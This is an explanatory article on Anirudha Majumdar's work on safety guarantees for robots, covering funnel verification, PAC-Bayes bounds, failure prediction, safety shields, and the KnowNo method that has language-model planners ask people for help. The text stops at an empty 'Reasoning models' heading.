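# Anirudha Majumdar on safety guarantees for robots and language-model planners that ask for help

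## Majumdar's career and his move from verified models to statistical guarantees

Anirudha Majumdar, a roboticist at Princeton University, studies what engineers can prove about a robot's safety or success before it enters a new situation. Testing cannot cover every such situation. A drone that flies safely through one forest may hit a tree in the next, and a household robot will work in kitchens its makers never saw. Majumdar first used mathematical models of flight to prove that a modelled aircraft would stay inside a computed region in any wind up to a stated strength. Since about 2018 he has worked mostly on a weaker guarantee that applies to many more robots, which is that a robot's failure rate will not exceed a stated limit.

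Majumdar earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering and mathematics from the University of Pennsylvania in 2011 and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT in 2016, then spent a year as a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford, according to the biography in Caltech's *Mechanical and Civil Engineering Seminar*. His adviser at MIT was Russ Tedrake, whose group studies how robots move. In Princeton University's notice for his 2016 talk, *Control of agile robots in complex environments with formal safety guarantees*, Majumdar said his goal was to push agile robots "to the brink of their hardware limits" while guaranteeing that they operate safely.

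He is now an associate professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering at Princeton, where he leads the Intelligent Robot Motion Lab. In April 2026, he and Aimy Wissa became the first co-directors of Princeton Robotics, a university-wide research initiative (Princeton Engineering, *Majumdar and Wissa are leading growth in ‘humanity-driven robotics’*, 2026). He also holds a 20% post as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's Robotics Safety & Alignment team, where he collaborates on testing robots run by large AI models.

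Majumdar teaches Princeton's introduction to robotics, in which students program small drones, and he has released the course materials publicly. His slides for the National Science Foundation, *CAREER* (2022), also describe work with a teacher-training program and with AI4ALL to bring robotics to school pupils. The lab's students have also studied its central question outside robotics. Zhiting Mei, for example, wrote papers with Majumdar on whether reasoning models can estimate their own uncertainty and on getting video-generating models to indicate their confidence.

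### Two kinds of guarantee

A robot's policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does. One might prove two quite different things about a policy.

Formal verification uses a mathematical model of a system to prove that the system stays safe under every disturbance within stated limits. Within those limits, the proof covers rare strong gusts of wind as well as ordinary breezes, as long as the model is accurate.

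A statistical guarantee bounds how often the robot fails over an environment distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the robot meets different situations. Usually nobody knows these probabilities, but engineers can collect i.i.d. samples, which are examples drawn independently from the same distribution. The guarantee's error rate, epsilon, is the allowed share of failures. Its confidence parameter, delta, is the chance that the samples were unrepresentative and the bound does not hold.

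Suppose engineers fix a policy, draw 300 environments and see it succeed in every one. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99 to the power 300, or about 4.9%. They can therefore claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence (delta = 5%), without writing equations for the robot. The robot may still fail, and the claim doesn't predict which runs will fail. It also doesn't apply to environments that the 300 samples don't represent.

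### Funnels: proving that an airplane stays on course

The fullest statement of Majumdar's early approach is *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (Majumdar and Tedrake, 2016), which he wrote with his adviser. They wanted an airplane to dodge obstacles that it detects only in flight. The proofs this approach relies on take minutes or hours to compute, far too long to do in the air, so they computed them beforehand and the airplane only had to choose among the precomputed maneuvers.

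On the ground, the engineer starts with a planned path, such as a bank to the left, and a feedback controller that steers the airplane back when it strays. Next, the engineer specifies the disturbances to allow for. In one simulated example, a crosswind could change a quadrotor's sideways acceleration by up to 0.1 meters per second squared in either direction. The engineer then looks for a "funnel", a time-varying region around the path, which the aircraft provably cannot leave if it starts inside the mouth.

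How does one prove that nothing gets out? Majumdar and Tedrake described the funnel with a function V, which is small near the planned path and larger further off, and a limit ρ that changes with time. The aircraft is inside the funnel whenever V ≤ ρ. The proof needs one condition, at every moment and for every allowed disturbance:

whenever V = ρ, dV/dt < dρ/dt

Whenever the aircraft is exactly on the funnel's wall, V grows more slowly than the limit does, so the aircraft cannot cross. This adapts an idea of the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who showed that one can prove a system stable by finding an energy-like function that always falls, without computing the system's trajectories. The airplane's state has 12 components, including its angles and speeds, and the funnel is a region in all 12 dimensions.

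The condition cannot be checked point by point, because there are infinitely many points. But if V, ρ and the equations of motion are all polynomials, checking it reduces to showing that certain polynomials are never negative. One way to show this is to write each polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 4x + 5 equals (x − 2)² + 1, which cannot be negative for any x. Sums-of-squares programming automates the search for such rewritings. A computer looks for a V and a ρ that pass the test and tries to make the funnel as narrow as possible, because a narrow funnel fits between more obstacles.

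In flight, the airplane's planner searches a library of stored funnels for one whose mouth contains the airplane's current state and whose body touches no obstacle. The laws of flight don't depend on position, so the planner can shift a funnel sideways or up and down to make it fit. If none fits, it uses a failsafe maneuver. The resulting choices can be surprising. In a simulation with a ground vehicle, a planner that maximized its distance from obstacles would have swerved around a pair of them. The funnels showed that it was safe to drive straight through the narrow gap but unsafe to swerve, because the swerve was more sensitive to disturbance.

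### The airplane experiments

The test aircraft was a 76.6-gram model airplane with a wingspan of 0.44 meters, flying indoors at about 12 miles per hour. Majumdar and Tedrake first checked a single funnel by launching the airplane 30 times from varying starting conditions. All 30 flights stayed inside. They then built a library of 40 maneuvers and set up 15 obstacle courses from poles and a hoop. About 35% of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than the wingspan. The planner received the obstacles' positions only after launch, and the airplane got through 14 of the 15 courses. Five more flights through one of the courses all succeeded. (When a bad launch triggered the failsafe, which happened a few times, the experimenters repeated the flight.)

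On the fifteenth course the airplane clipped a pole. The planner had picked one of the most aggressive maneuvers, during which the controller's commands exceeded the control surfaces' limits. The method can account for these limits, but Majumdar and Tedrake had left them out to save computing time. They had also left model uncertainty out of the funnel they validated, and they checked the wall condition at 10 sampled moments instead of continuously, which they acknowledge does not give an exact certificate.

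The hardware flights therefore show that the model of the airplane was good, but they don't quite demonstrate the full proof. If the launches are treated as i.i.d. samples, 30 clean flights alone support only the claim that this maneuver leaves its funnel less than about 10% of the time, with delta at 5%. Any stronger claim has to come from the mathematics, which can fail to apply in practice. The theorem was correct, but one of its assumptions was false on the flight that clipped the pole.

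### Trading precision for size

Sums-of-squares programs also grow very quickly. To test a polynomial, the computer searches for a matrix with one row for each product of variables that might appear inside a square. In *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017), Ahmadi and Majumdar counted 879,801 unknowns for a polynomial of degree four in 50 variables. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, a condition that solvers handle slowly. Ahmadi and Majumdar put the practical limit at roughly a dozen variables for problems without special structure to exploit, and the airplane model already has about that many.

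They addressed this by searching a smaller set of matrices that are easier to recognize. DSOS accepts only matrices in which each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Every such matrix is positive semidefinite, and the test needs only linear programming, a well-established and fast method for large-scale optimization. SDSOS also accepts matrices that pass after a rescaling, but it takes somewhat more computation. Anything either method certifies is true, but both fail to certify some true statements, so the safe regions they find are smaller.

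On a six-link pendulum with 12 state variables, DSOS took about 10 seconds and SDSOS about 26, against 1,526 seconds for sums of squares with the faster of two solvers. Ahmadi and Majumdar called the SDSOS region only slightly more conservative, with a size ratio of 0.79. But that ratio is per dimension, so over 12 dimensions the SDSOS region has only about 6% of the volume of the sums-of-squares region. The better argument for the method is that it handles larger systems. Sums of squares ran out of memory above 12 states, while DSOS and SDSOS handled 22, and SDSOS produced a balancing controller for a 30-state model of the humanoid robot ATLAS in about 22 minutes.

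### How bad is bad?

Verification treats every allowed disturbance alike, however improbable. At Stanford, Majumdar studied how to quantify risk when some danger is unavoidable. The usual measures are the average cost and the worst case, but the average can look acceptable even if a car sometimes crashes, and a car that had to avoid crashing under all circumstances could never drive.

To find something in between, Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagined a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit money against the costs a robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. They assumed that all costs are in money, and then, borrowing from finance, proposed six axioms for a sensible agency:

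- Monotonicity: if robot A costs at least as much as robot B whatever happens, A's deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of $10 adds exactly $10 to the deposit.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly.
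- Comonotone additivity: if the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, there is no such discount.
- Law invariance: the deposit depends only on how probable each cost is, and not on which event brings it about.

Popular measures of risk violate these requirements, even though the requirements seem obvious. Many roboticists score risk as the average cost plus the variance. Suppose one controller's cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and a second controller's costs in the same four cases are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second is never better and sometimes worse. A robot using this measure would still pick the second, which scores 3.44 against the first's 3.75 because its costs are less spread out.

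Majumdar and Pavone offer conditional value at risk (CVaR) as their main example of a risk measure. It is the average cost over the worst share of runs, where the user sets the share. In a hypothetical case, one robot incurs a cost of 1 on every run, while another incurs 100 on 1% of runs and nothing otherwise. Both have an average cost of 1, but CVaR over the worst 1% of runs is 1 for the first robot and 100 for the second.

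| Measure | Costs 1 every time | Costs 100 on 1% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Value at risk, 1% | 1 | 0 |

The two robots differ in CVaR but not in average cost. The last row shows a related measure, value at risk, which is the smallest cost that the robot exceeds on no more than 1% of runs. The second robot is safer by this measure, because the disasters all fall within the 1% of runs it leaves out. Value at risk fails subadditivity, while CVaR satisfies all six axioms. Every measure that satisfies all six is a weighted average of CVaRs at different shares.

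Majumdar and Pavone acknowledged unresolved problems. It is unclear what hedging would mean for a humanoid that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on target at once, so subadditivity may not belong in low-level control. Sequential decisions are harder still, because a robot that applies CVaR to its total cost can reject a plan now even though it would accept the plan from every state it could reach one step later. Assessing risk step by step and compounding the results removes this inconsistency but makes the final number hard to interpret.

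The value-at-risk row is also relevant to the statistical guarantees, because a bound on the error rate doesn't account for how severe each failure is. A dropped cup counts the same as a house fire unless the definition of failure distinguishes them.

### Why cameras and learned policies defeat the proof

Majumdar and Tedrake had already acknowledged a limit of their method. Their planner relied on a perception system that never missed an obstacle, and in the laboratory they used a motion-capture system for this. Real perception systems do miss obstacles, and once that can happen, they wrote, "we can only hope for probabilistic guarantees".

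The problem is much worse for a policy that learns to act directly from camera images. Even a small grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 numbers, while sums of squares can handle only a dozen variables. I doubt that size is the most fundamental problem, though, since DSOS shows that this limit can be raised somewhat.

A funnel requires a list of every permitted disturbance and an equation for how the system responds to each. Nobody can write inequalities that describe all kitchens, with their furniture and lighting, or an equation for the image a camera will record in each, so there is no dV/dt to check.

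The titles of Majumdar's grants show when his approach changed. Amazon Science's *Anirudha Majumdar* lists a 2018 award for "Grasping novel objects with provable guarantees via generalization theory". Generalization theory is the branch of machine learning that studies when success on training examples carries over to new ones. In the 2022 slides, Majumdar described the technical challenge as "Generalization to environments unseen during training". By 2023, in the abstract of a talk at Stanford University, he had added instructions in everyday language to the problem and was asking how to measure uncertainty so that "robots know when they don't know and can act accordingly".

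Majumdar used generalization theory to develop PAC-Bayes Control, which bounds how poorly a learned policy performs on average in new environments. KnowNo uses another statistical tool, conformal prediction, to make a language-model planner ask a person for help when it is unsure. With either method, the engineer no longer has to describe a kitchen in inequalities, but must collect enough examples from the distribution of kitchens in which the robot will work.

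## Guarantees for learned robot policies in unfamiliar environments

A drone that flies safely through 1,000 training courses may have learned only those courses rather than how to avoid obstacles, a problem machine-learning researchers call overfitting. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, derived a limit on how much worse a learned policy can do in new environments than it did in training.

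Majumdar and colleagues took the limit from a theorem about ordinary machine learning, where a program receives one input, such as a photograph, and returns one answer. The theorem assumes independent samples from the same distribution, but a drone makes many decisions in a flight, and each depends on the ones before. The researchers therefore treated the whole environment as the input and the whole flight as the answer. Flights through independently drawn environments are independent of each other, so the theorem applies unchanged.

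Engineers only need to run the policy in each training environment, usually in a simulator, and score the run with a cost between 0 and 1. If a collision costs 1 and a clean run costs 0, the average cost is the failure rate.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

Before looking at the training environments, engineers assign a probability to each policy. These probabilities are called the prior. For example, they might give 50 simple steering rules equal probability. Training shifts probability towards the policies that do well, producing the posterior. In use, the robot draws a policy at random from the posterior. Both terms come from Bayesian statistics, but the bound holds even if the prior was a bad guess.

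With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N training environments:

true cost ≤ training cost + √[ (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ]

The true cost is the average cost over new environments and over policies drawn from the posterior. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the posterior from the prior. It is zero if training changed nothing, and ln 50, or about 3.9, if training puts all the probability on one of 50 rules that were equally likely under the prior. KL can be much larger for a neural network. A policy that changed a lot to fit its training environments may have memorized them, so the bound gets looser as KL grows.

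In an invented example, the KL is 5, delta is 0.01 and the failure rate in training is 5%. With 1,000 environments, the added term is √(13.75/2,000), or about 0.083, so the guaranteed success rate is about 87%. With 10,000 environments, the term falls to about 0.027 and the guarantee rises to about 92%. If the KL were 50, the guarantee from 1,000 environments would be only 78%.

Training minimizes the whole right-hand side, not just the training cost. Majumdar and colleagues then use a tighter version of the theorem to compute the guarantee they report, which is stronger when failures are rare. In the invented example with 1,000 environments, this version raises the guarantee from 87% to about 90.5%.

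They tried this first on a simulated ground vehicle with 50 steering rules, and estimated its true success rate from 100,000 further courses (delta was 0.01 throughout):

| Training environments | Guaranteed success | Estimated true success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

Adding environments hardly improved the vehicle's performance but did improve the guarantee. An ordinary test can give a similar guarantee. Nine failures in 100 new courses would show, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 18%. But such a test needs environments that were not used in training, whereas PAC-Bayes Control uses the same 100 environments to train the policy and to compute the guarantee.

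The bound was looser for a neural network that grasped objects in simulation. After training on 2,000 objects, it had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%, and it lifted 82.0% of 1,000 new ones. The same network trained without the KL penalty lifted 78.0% and had no guarantee.

### The drone test

For a hardware test, Majumdar and colleagues used the Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone that takes off vertically and then flies like an airplane. They trained it on 1,000 simulated courses, choosing among 100 steering rules, and obtained a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% with 99% confidence. (Princeton University's *Machine learning guarantees robots' performance in unknown territory* gives 88.4%.) The drone then flew at two meters per second through cardboard cylinders in a netted area, for five seconds at a time, and avoided collisions in 18 of 20 trials.

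That is a 90% success rate, but 20 flights are weak evidence of a close match. On their own, they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A drone with a true success rate of 75% would do at least this well in about one of every 11 sets of 20 flights.

The theorem also did not strictly cover the flights, because the training courses were simulated and the test courses were real. Majumdar and colleagues had fitted their simulator to measurements of the drone's flight. The Swing cannot detect obstacles, so a motion-capture system was used to calculate what an onboard depth sensor would have measured. As with the model airplane, the flights mainly tested how accurately the system had been modeled.

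In 2020, Majumdar put his lab's guarantees at about 80% to 95%, depending on the task, and said that for a drone in a real environment "95% probably isn't good enough".

With a KL of 5, a delta of 0.01 and a policy that never fails in training, it would take about nine million environments to guarantee a 99.9% success rate using the simple bound. With the tighter version, it would take about 15,000, which is feasible in a simulator. It would be harder to find a policy that doesn't fail in any of them.

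### Better starting points

One way to improve the bound is to choose a better prior, so that training has to change it less. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020), Allen Ren, Sushant Veer and Majumdar took the prior from human demonstrations. Ren demonstrated picking up mugs by steering a simulated arm with a 3D computer mouse. Princeton University reported that a real arm running the resulting policy picked up 25 different mugs by their rims, and that a policy for pushing boxes succeeded 93% of the time on easier tasks and 80% on harder ones.

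In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (2020), Veer and Majumdar reduced the number of choices the robot has to make by having the policy pick from ready-made movements, such as going straight or turning, instead of setting a force or speed at every instant. In simulation, a four-legged robot crossed unseen terrain, with slopes of up to 35 degrees, in 80% of trials.

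Farid and Majumdar also extended the theory to meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. A guarantee must cover how well the system generalizes to new tasks and how well it generalizes from the few examples within each task. *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (2021) uses PAC-Bayes for the first and uniform stability for the second. Uniform stability is a limit on how much the result can change when one example changes.

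### When the new environments are different

The main objection to the bound is that, like every statistical guarantee, it covers only environments from the training distribution. A robot trained on mugs has no guarantee for bowls. Real robots meet this problem constantly, and more data from the training distribution doesn't help.

Majumdar's lab has tried to make the policy robust in advance. *PAC-Bayes Control* already contained a version of the bound for shifted environments, in which the engineer limits the KL divergence between the new distribution and the training one. The calculation finds the highest true cost consistent with the training data, then how high any shift within the limit could raise it. In simulation, Majumdar and colleagues trained a vehicle among mostly small obstacles and tested it among larger ones, whose average radius was 0.11 meters greater. With 5,000 training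 environments, they could guarantee 80.3% success after the shift, and the estimated true rate was 91.8%. The guarantee was about nine percentage points lower than the 89.0% they would have obtained by training directly on the larger obstacles.

They could calculate the size of this shift because they had written the program that generated the obstacles, but nobody can calculate it for kitchens. This measure is also infinite whenever the new distribution contains something the training distribution could never produce, so the robust bound cannot cover a switch from mugs to bowls if bowls were impossible in training.

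*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (2021) describes a way to train policies for shifts that are hard to specify. One step generates environments in which the current policy does badly, and the other trains the policy to do better in them. The goal is to minimize expected cost under the worst distribution in a chosen set that includes the original distribution. The set needs to be broad enough to cover the shifts that matter, but not so broad that the robot prepares for unrealistic environments.

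#### Noticing the shift

A robot could instead detect when its guarantee no longer applies. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, used the PAC-Bayes bound to do this. If a policy is guaranteed to fail at most 10% of the time but fails far more often, either something very improbable has happened or the environments have changed.

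The detector takes the average cost in the new environments and subtracts the guaranteed limit and an allowance for chance that shrinks with more trials. If the result is above zero, it reports a shift. Suppose a robot arm with a 10% limit fails on three objects in a row, for an average cost of 1. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the allowance after three trials is about 0.73, and 1 − 0.10 − 0.73 is above zero, so the detector reports a shift. In the hardware experiment, an arm trained on 500 simulated mugs had the same 10% limit. The detector flagged bowls after three attempted grasps but did not flag ordinary mugs.

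This version of the bound applies to a single policy drawn from the posterior as well as to the average over all of them. The detector responds only to changes that hurt the robot's performance, whereas new lighting alone sets off many detectors that look for unusual images. A matching test can confirm, with its own limit on the error rate, that the new environments are no harder than the old ones. If neither test is conclusive, the result is "unknown".

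The obvious weakness is that the robot has to do badly before it learns anything. That is tolerable with mugs but less so with drones. In the drone experiments, Farid and colleagues increased the penalty as the aircraft came close to an obstacle, so that near misses counted too. The 5% limit also assumes that the number of trials is fixed beforehand, so a robot that checked after every grasp could exceed it.

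#### Predicting the failure

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) tried to stop a robot before it fails. They left a drone's policy unchanged and trained a second neural network to predict crashes from the drone's four most recent depth images. The drone needs about half a second to stop, so the warning must come at least that long before a crash. Here the PAC-Bayes bound applies to the predictor's errors, which include both missed crashes and false alarms.

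The guarantee capped the predictor's error rate at 12.8% for randomly placed obstacles and 15.4% for obstacles hidden behind other obstacles. Over 30 real flights, 15 in each setting, the predictor caught all 11 that would have ended in a crash and raised three false alarms. This is encouraging, but a predictor that misses a fifth of crashes would still have about a 9% chance of catching all 11.

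A failure predictor with a low error rate can also be useless. If one flight in a hundred ends in a crash, a predictor that always reports "safe" is 99% accurate but misses every crash. Farid and colleagues therefore derived separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms, and added a weight that lets engineers trade one against the other. These bounds depend on how many failures the training data contain. The drone policies crashed in 25% and 51% of simulated runs, so their data included many failures. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningful bound may take a very large number of samples for a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

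Failure prediction addresses the failures that the original guarantee permits even when the distribution of environments hasn't changed. It doesn't resolve the objection about distribution shift, because its bounds also assume that the environments come from the training distribution.

### Adding a shield

Some roboticists want a different kind of assurance. Princeton's Safe Robotics Lab, headed by Jaime Fisac, holds that "safety means more than a low probability of failure" and that people should know a system will anticipate hazards and avoid them before they can cause harm. By this standard, a home robot that collides with people in 5% of homes is unsafe, even if that figure is known with high confidence.

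Fisac and Majumdar jointly supervised *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022), which tries to combine the two approaches. It gives a robot a performance policy, which heads for the goal, and a backup policy, which only avoids obstacles. Before each action of the performance policy, a "shield" estimates how close the robot would come to an obstacle if it took that action and then behaved as safely as possible. If that distance is too small, the backup policy takes over for that step.

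The estimate comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. Let g measure danger, rising to zero when the robot touches an obstacle. Leaving out a discount factor that training gradually removes, the danger Q of an action is:

Q(now, action) = max{ g(now), min Q(next step, any action) }

Because of the maximum, Q measures the worst moment of the whole future path, and the minimum means that the robot is assumed to choose the best actions from the next step on. Because g changes smoothly with distance, the robot can learn from near misses, whereas with methods that record only whether a collision happened, it has to learn from collisions.

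The robot first practices in simulated rooms with randomly arranged furniture, which yields the prior, and then in rooms like those it will work in, which yields the posterior and the bound. The second stage keeps the networks fixed and adjusts only the probabilities of a short list of numbers that select among routes around obstacles. The KL divergence between the posterior and the prior therefore depends only on those probabilities.

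With 1,000 realistic room layouts, the shield raised the guaranteed success rate from 29.7% to 70.1%, and the guaranteed rate of avoiding collisions from 30.4% to 70.8%. Hsu and colleagues also ran a four-legged robot three times in each of ten real indoor locations. With the shield, the robot avoided collisions in 26 of the 30 trials and reached the goal in 23, compared with 13 without the shield. With a rival method that used a different kind of safety layer, it reached the goal in 20, so most of the improvement seems to come from having any safety layer at all.

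The guarantee is still statistical. Reachability analysis gives a proof when engineers know the equations of motion and the obstacles, but here a neural network estimates Q from camera images and can be wrong. In one simulated run, the backup policy steered the robot away from an obstacle, then towards a wall, and could not get it out again. In one of the real rooms, the backup policy kept intervening, and the robot never reached its goal.

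The theorem guarantees the average performance of the whole system, including the shield's mistakes. With a bound of 70.8%, the robot could still collide in about 29% of environments. The theorem also assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the training rooms. Those were simulated because a tight bound requires at least a few hundred environments, more than a university lab can furnish. The shield makes the robot anticipate hazards, as Fisac's lab asks, but nobody can yet know that it will do so every time.

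### What a sensor allows

A guarantee can be low because the policy is poor or because the robot's sensor provides too little information for any policy to do better. Majumdar has worked with Vincent Pacelli on telling these cases apart. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (2022) uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that limits how often anyone can guess a hidden fact correctly from partial information. This gives an upper limit on how well any policy can perform with a given task and sensor.

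In a simple case, we can work out the maximum success rate by hand. Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to block the left or right side of a corridor, and the robot's only sensor identifies the blocked side correctly 90% of the time. If the robot has one chance to choose a side, no policy can succeed in more than 90% of corridors. Engineers who need 95% would have to buy a better sensor or let the robot slow down and take more readings, because more training could not raise the limit.

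## How KnowNo decides when a robot should ask for help

Large language models (LLMs) let people instruct robots in ordinary sentences. An LLM planner reads an instruction and a description of the scene, then chooses the robot's next step. In earlier work from Majumdar's lab, *Leveraging Language for Accelerated Learning of Tool Manipulation* (2022), Ren, Govil and colleagues gave a robot written descriptions of tools, which helped it learn faster to push, lift, sweep and hammer with new ones. Using an LLM to plan is riskier, because LLMs often give wrong answers as confidently as right ones. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, the planner may choose a metal one and start a fire.

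*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo to reduce this risk. The user chooses what share of tasks the robot should complete, and KnowNo is designed to reach that share with as little human help as possible.

### From an instruction to a question

The LLM first lists four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the program adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed. The LLM is then prompted to choose the correct option. LLMs generate text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the probabilities of the five letters can serve as scores. Ren and colleagues score letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

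The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold, and these options form the prediction set. If only one option is in the set, the robot carries it out, and if there are several, it asks a person to choose.

In an example from Ren and colleagues, a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on a counter, and a person asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave. The threshold is 0.21.

| Possible next step | Score | Kept? |
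| --- | --- | --- |
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.08 | No |
| Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.03 | No |

Two options are left, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. The near tie triggers the question, so KnowNo doesn't need information about the danger of metal in a microwave. But if the LLM had given the metal bowl a score of 0.90, the robot would have microwaved it without asking.

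### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's scores to build sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. Engineers collect scenarios from the distribution in which the robot will work, and a person marks the correct option in each. The engineers then subtract the LLM's score for that option from one to get the nonconformity score, which is high when the LLM gave the correct option a low probability.

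Suppose there are 400 scenarios and the allowed error rate, epsilon, is 0.15. The engineers sort the 400 nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341

If the 341st smallest score is 0.79, the threshold is 1 − 0.79, or 0.21.

This works because the nonconformity score of a new scenario from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever that happens the right option is in the prediction set. The guarantee holds even if the LLM is bad, but a bad LLM gets a lower confidence threshold, which means larger sets and more questions.

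However, this 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. They draw only one and keep using it, and its 400 scenarios might be unusually easy. If they use the 341st smallest score, there is about a 1% chance that the true rate is below roughly 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore add a confidence parameter, delta, of 0.01. The true rate for a given calibration set follows a known distribution (a Beta distribution), so they can calculate how much stricter the calibration has to be. With 400 scenarios, they calibrate as if epsilon were about 0.11, using the 357th smallest score. The robot asks for help more often, but engineers can be 99% confident that at least 85% of its prediction sets will contain the right option.

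This becomes a guarantee about tasks if the person always picks the right option when it is in the set and the robot always carries it out. The robot then fails only when the right option is missing from the set. Ren and colleagues also prove that the sets are as small as possible on average if the LLM's scores match the true probabilities. This minimizes the average number of options a person has to consider, but not necessarily the number of questions the robot asks.

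### Plans with several steps

A robot that sorts three objects has to make several choices. If each of three choices had an independent 85% chance of being covered, all three would be covered only 61% of the time. The choices aren't actually independent, because moving one object changes the scene for the next choice.

Ren and colleagues solve this by treating the whole task as one sample, much as PAC-Bayes Control did for flights. They score each calibration task by its lowest-scoring correct step. The prediction sets contain every step of a correct sequence exactly when the lowest-scoring step reaches the threshold, so a threshold calibrated on these lowest scores covers the entire plan. The robot can apply this threshold at each step without knowing what comes later.

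### The 2023 experiments

In one hardware experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to the preferences of a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit but not donuts. The LLM, Google's PaLM 2-L, received only some of these preferences. In another hardware experiment, a mobile robot in an office kitchen put objects into drawers, bins or a microwave, following instructions that were often ambiguous.

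The baseline in both experiments treats the LLM's scores as true probabilities and adds options, starting with the most likely, until their total passes a threshold. Ren and colleagues chose this threshold so that the baseline's plans succeeded as often as KnowNo's in simulation, and could then compare how much help each method needed.

| Experiment | Method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with help |
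| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting | Baseline | none guaranteed | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting | Never asks | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Baseline | none guaranteed | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo came close to its target in the sorting experiment, but with only 50 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 85%. Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate, but the robot needed help in 92% of trials to reach a fairly modest target. It asked at 58% of individual steps, compared with 72% for the baseline.

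KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can execute it. In the kitchen tests, the plans were correct 87% of the time, so the guarantee held, but the robot completed only 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target.

Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen scenarios with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, without the physical robot. This model was biased towards options D and E, whatever they contained. Conformal prediction compensated for the worse scores by triggering more questions, so the plans still succeeded 87% of the time, but the help rate rose to 86%.

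### Better scores, fewer questions

A robot could satisfy the guarantee by asking about everything, so the guarantee's value depends on how informative the LLM's scores are. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac tried to improve the scores by having the LLM reason about ambiguity first. All three were at Princeton, but Majumdar was not an author.

They built a library of 400 tasks for which people had marked the valid options, and had the LLM explain why those options were valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program retrieves the three most similar tasks and shows their explanations to the LLM as examples. The LLM reasons about the new task, then scores its options, and conformal prediction sets the threshold as before.

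Liang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks, many of them involving safety. At a target of 85%, KnowNo asked for help on 51.3% of the unambiguous tasks, and introspective planning on 6.4%. Introspective planning also had a lower overall help rate (63% against 77.5%) and a slightly higher success rate (87.5% against 84.5%).

They also pointed out that a robot can ask the wrong question. If someone wants a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite or an apple, KnowNo counts this as a success because the right drink is on the list. About half of KnowNo's prediction sets contained an option that didn't fit the instruction, compared with 27.5% for introspective planning.

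In the same experiment, Liang and colleagues also skipped conformal prediction and had the LLM name the valid options after reasoning. The robot succeeded 96.5% of the time and never asked for help unnecessarily. This version did better than conformal prediction on almost every measure, though it has no guarantee. An engineer could still bound its failure rate by testing it on fresh tasks, as with any fixed policy, but couldn't choose a success rate in advance and have the robot adjust how often it asks.

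Another approach is to change the LLM itself. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tuned planners to produce smaller prediction sets. Their training adds a penalty when the set contains both the correct action and a wrong one, but not when the correct action is missing, so the model first learns to be right and then to rule out alternatives. Because the threshold changes as the model does, they recalculate it periodically during training. They report lower help rates than with other fine-tuning methods. They calibrate the finished model in the usual way, which preserves the guarantee.

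#### Reasoning models

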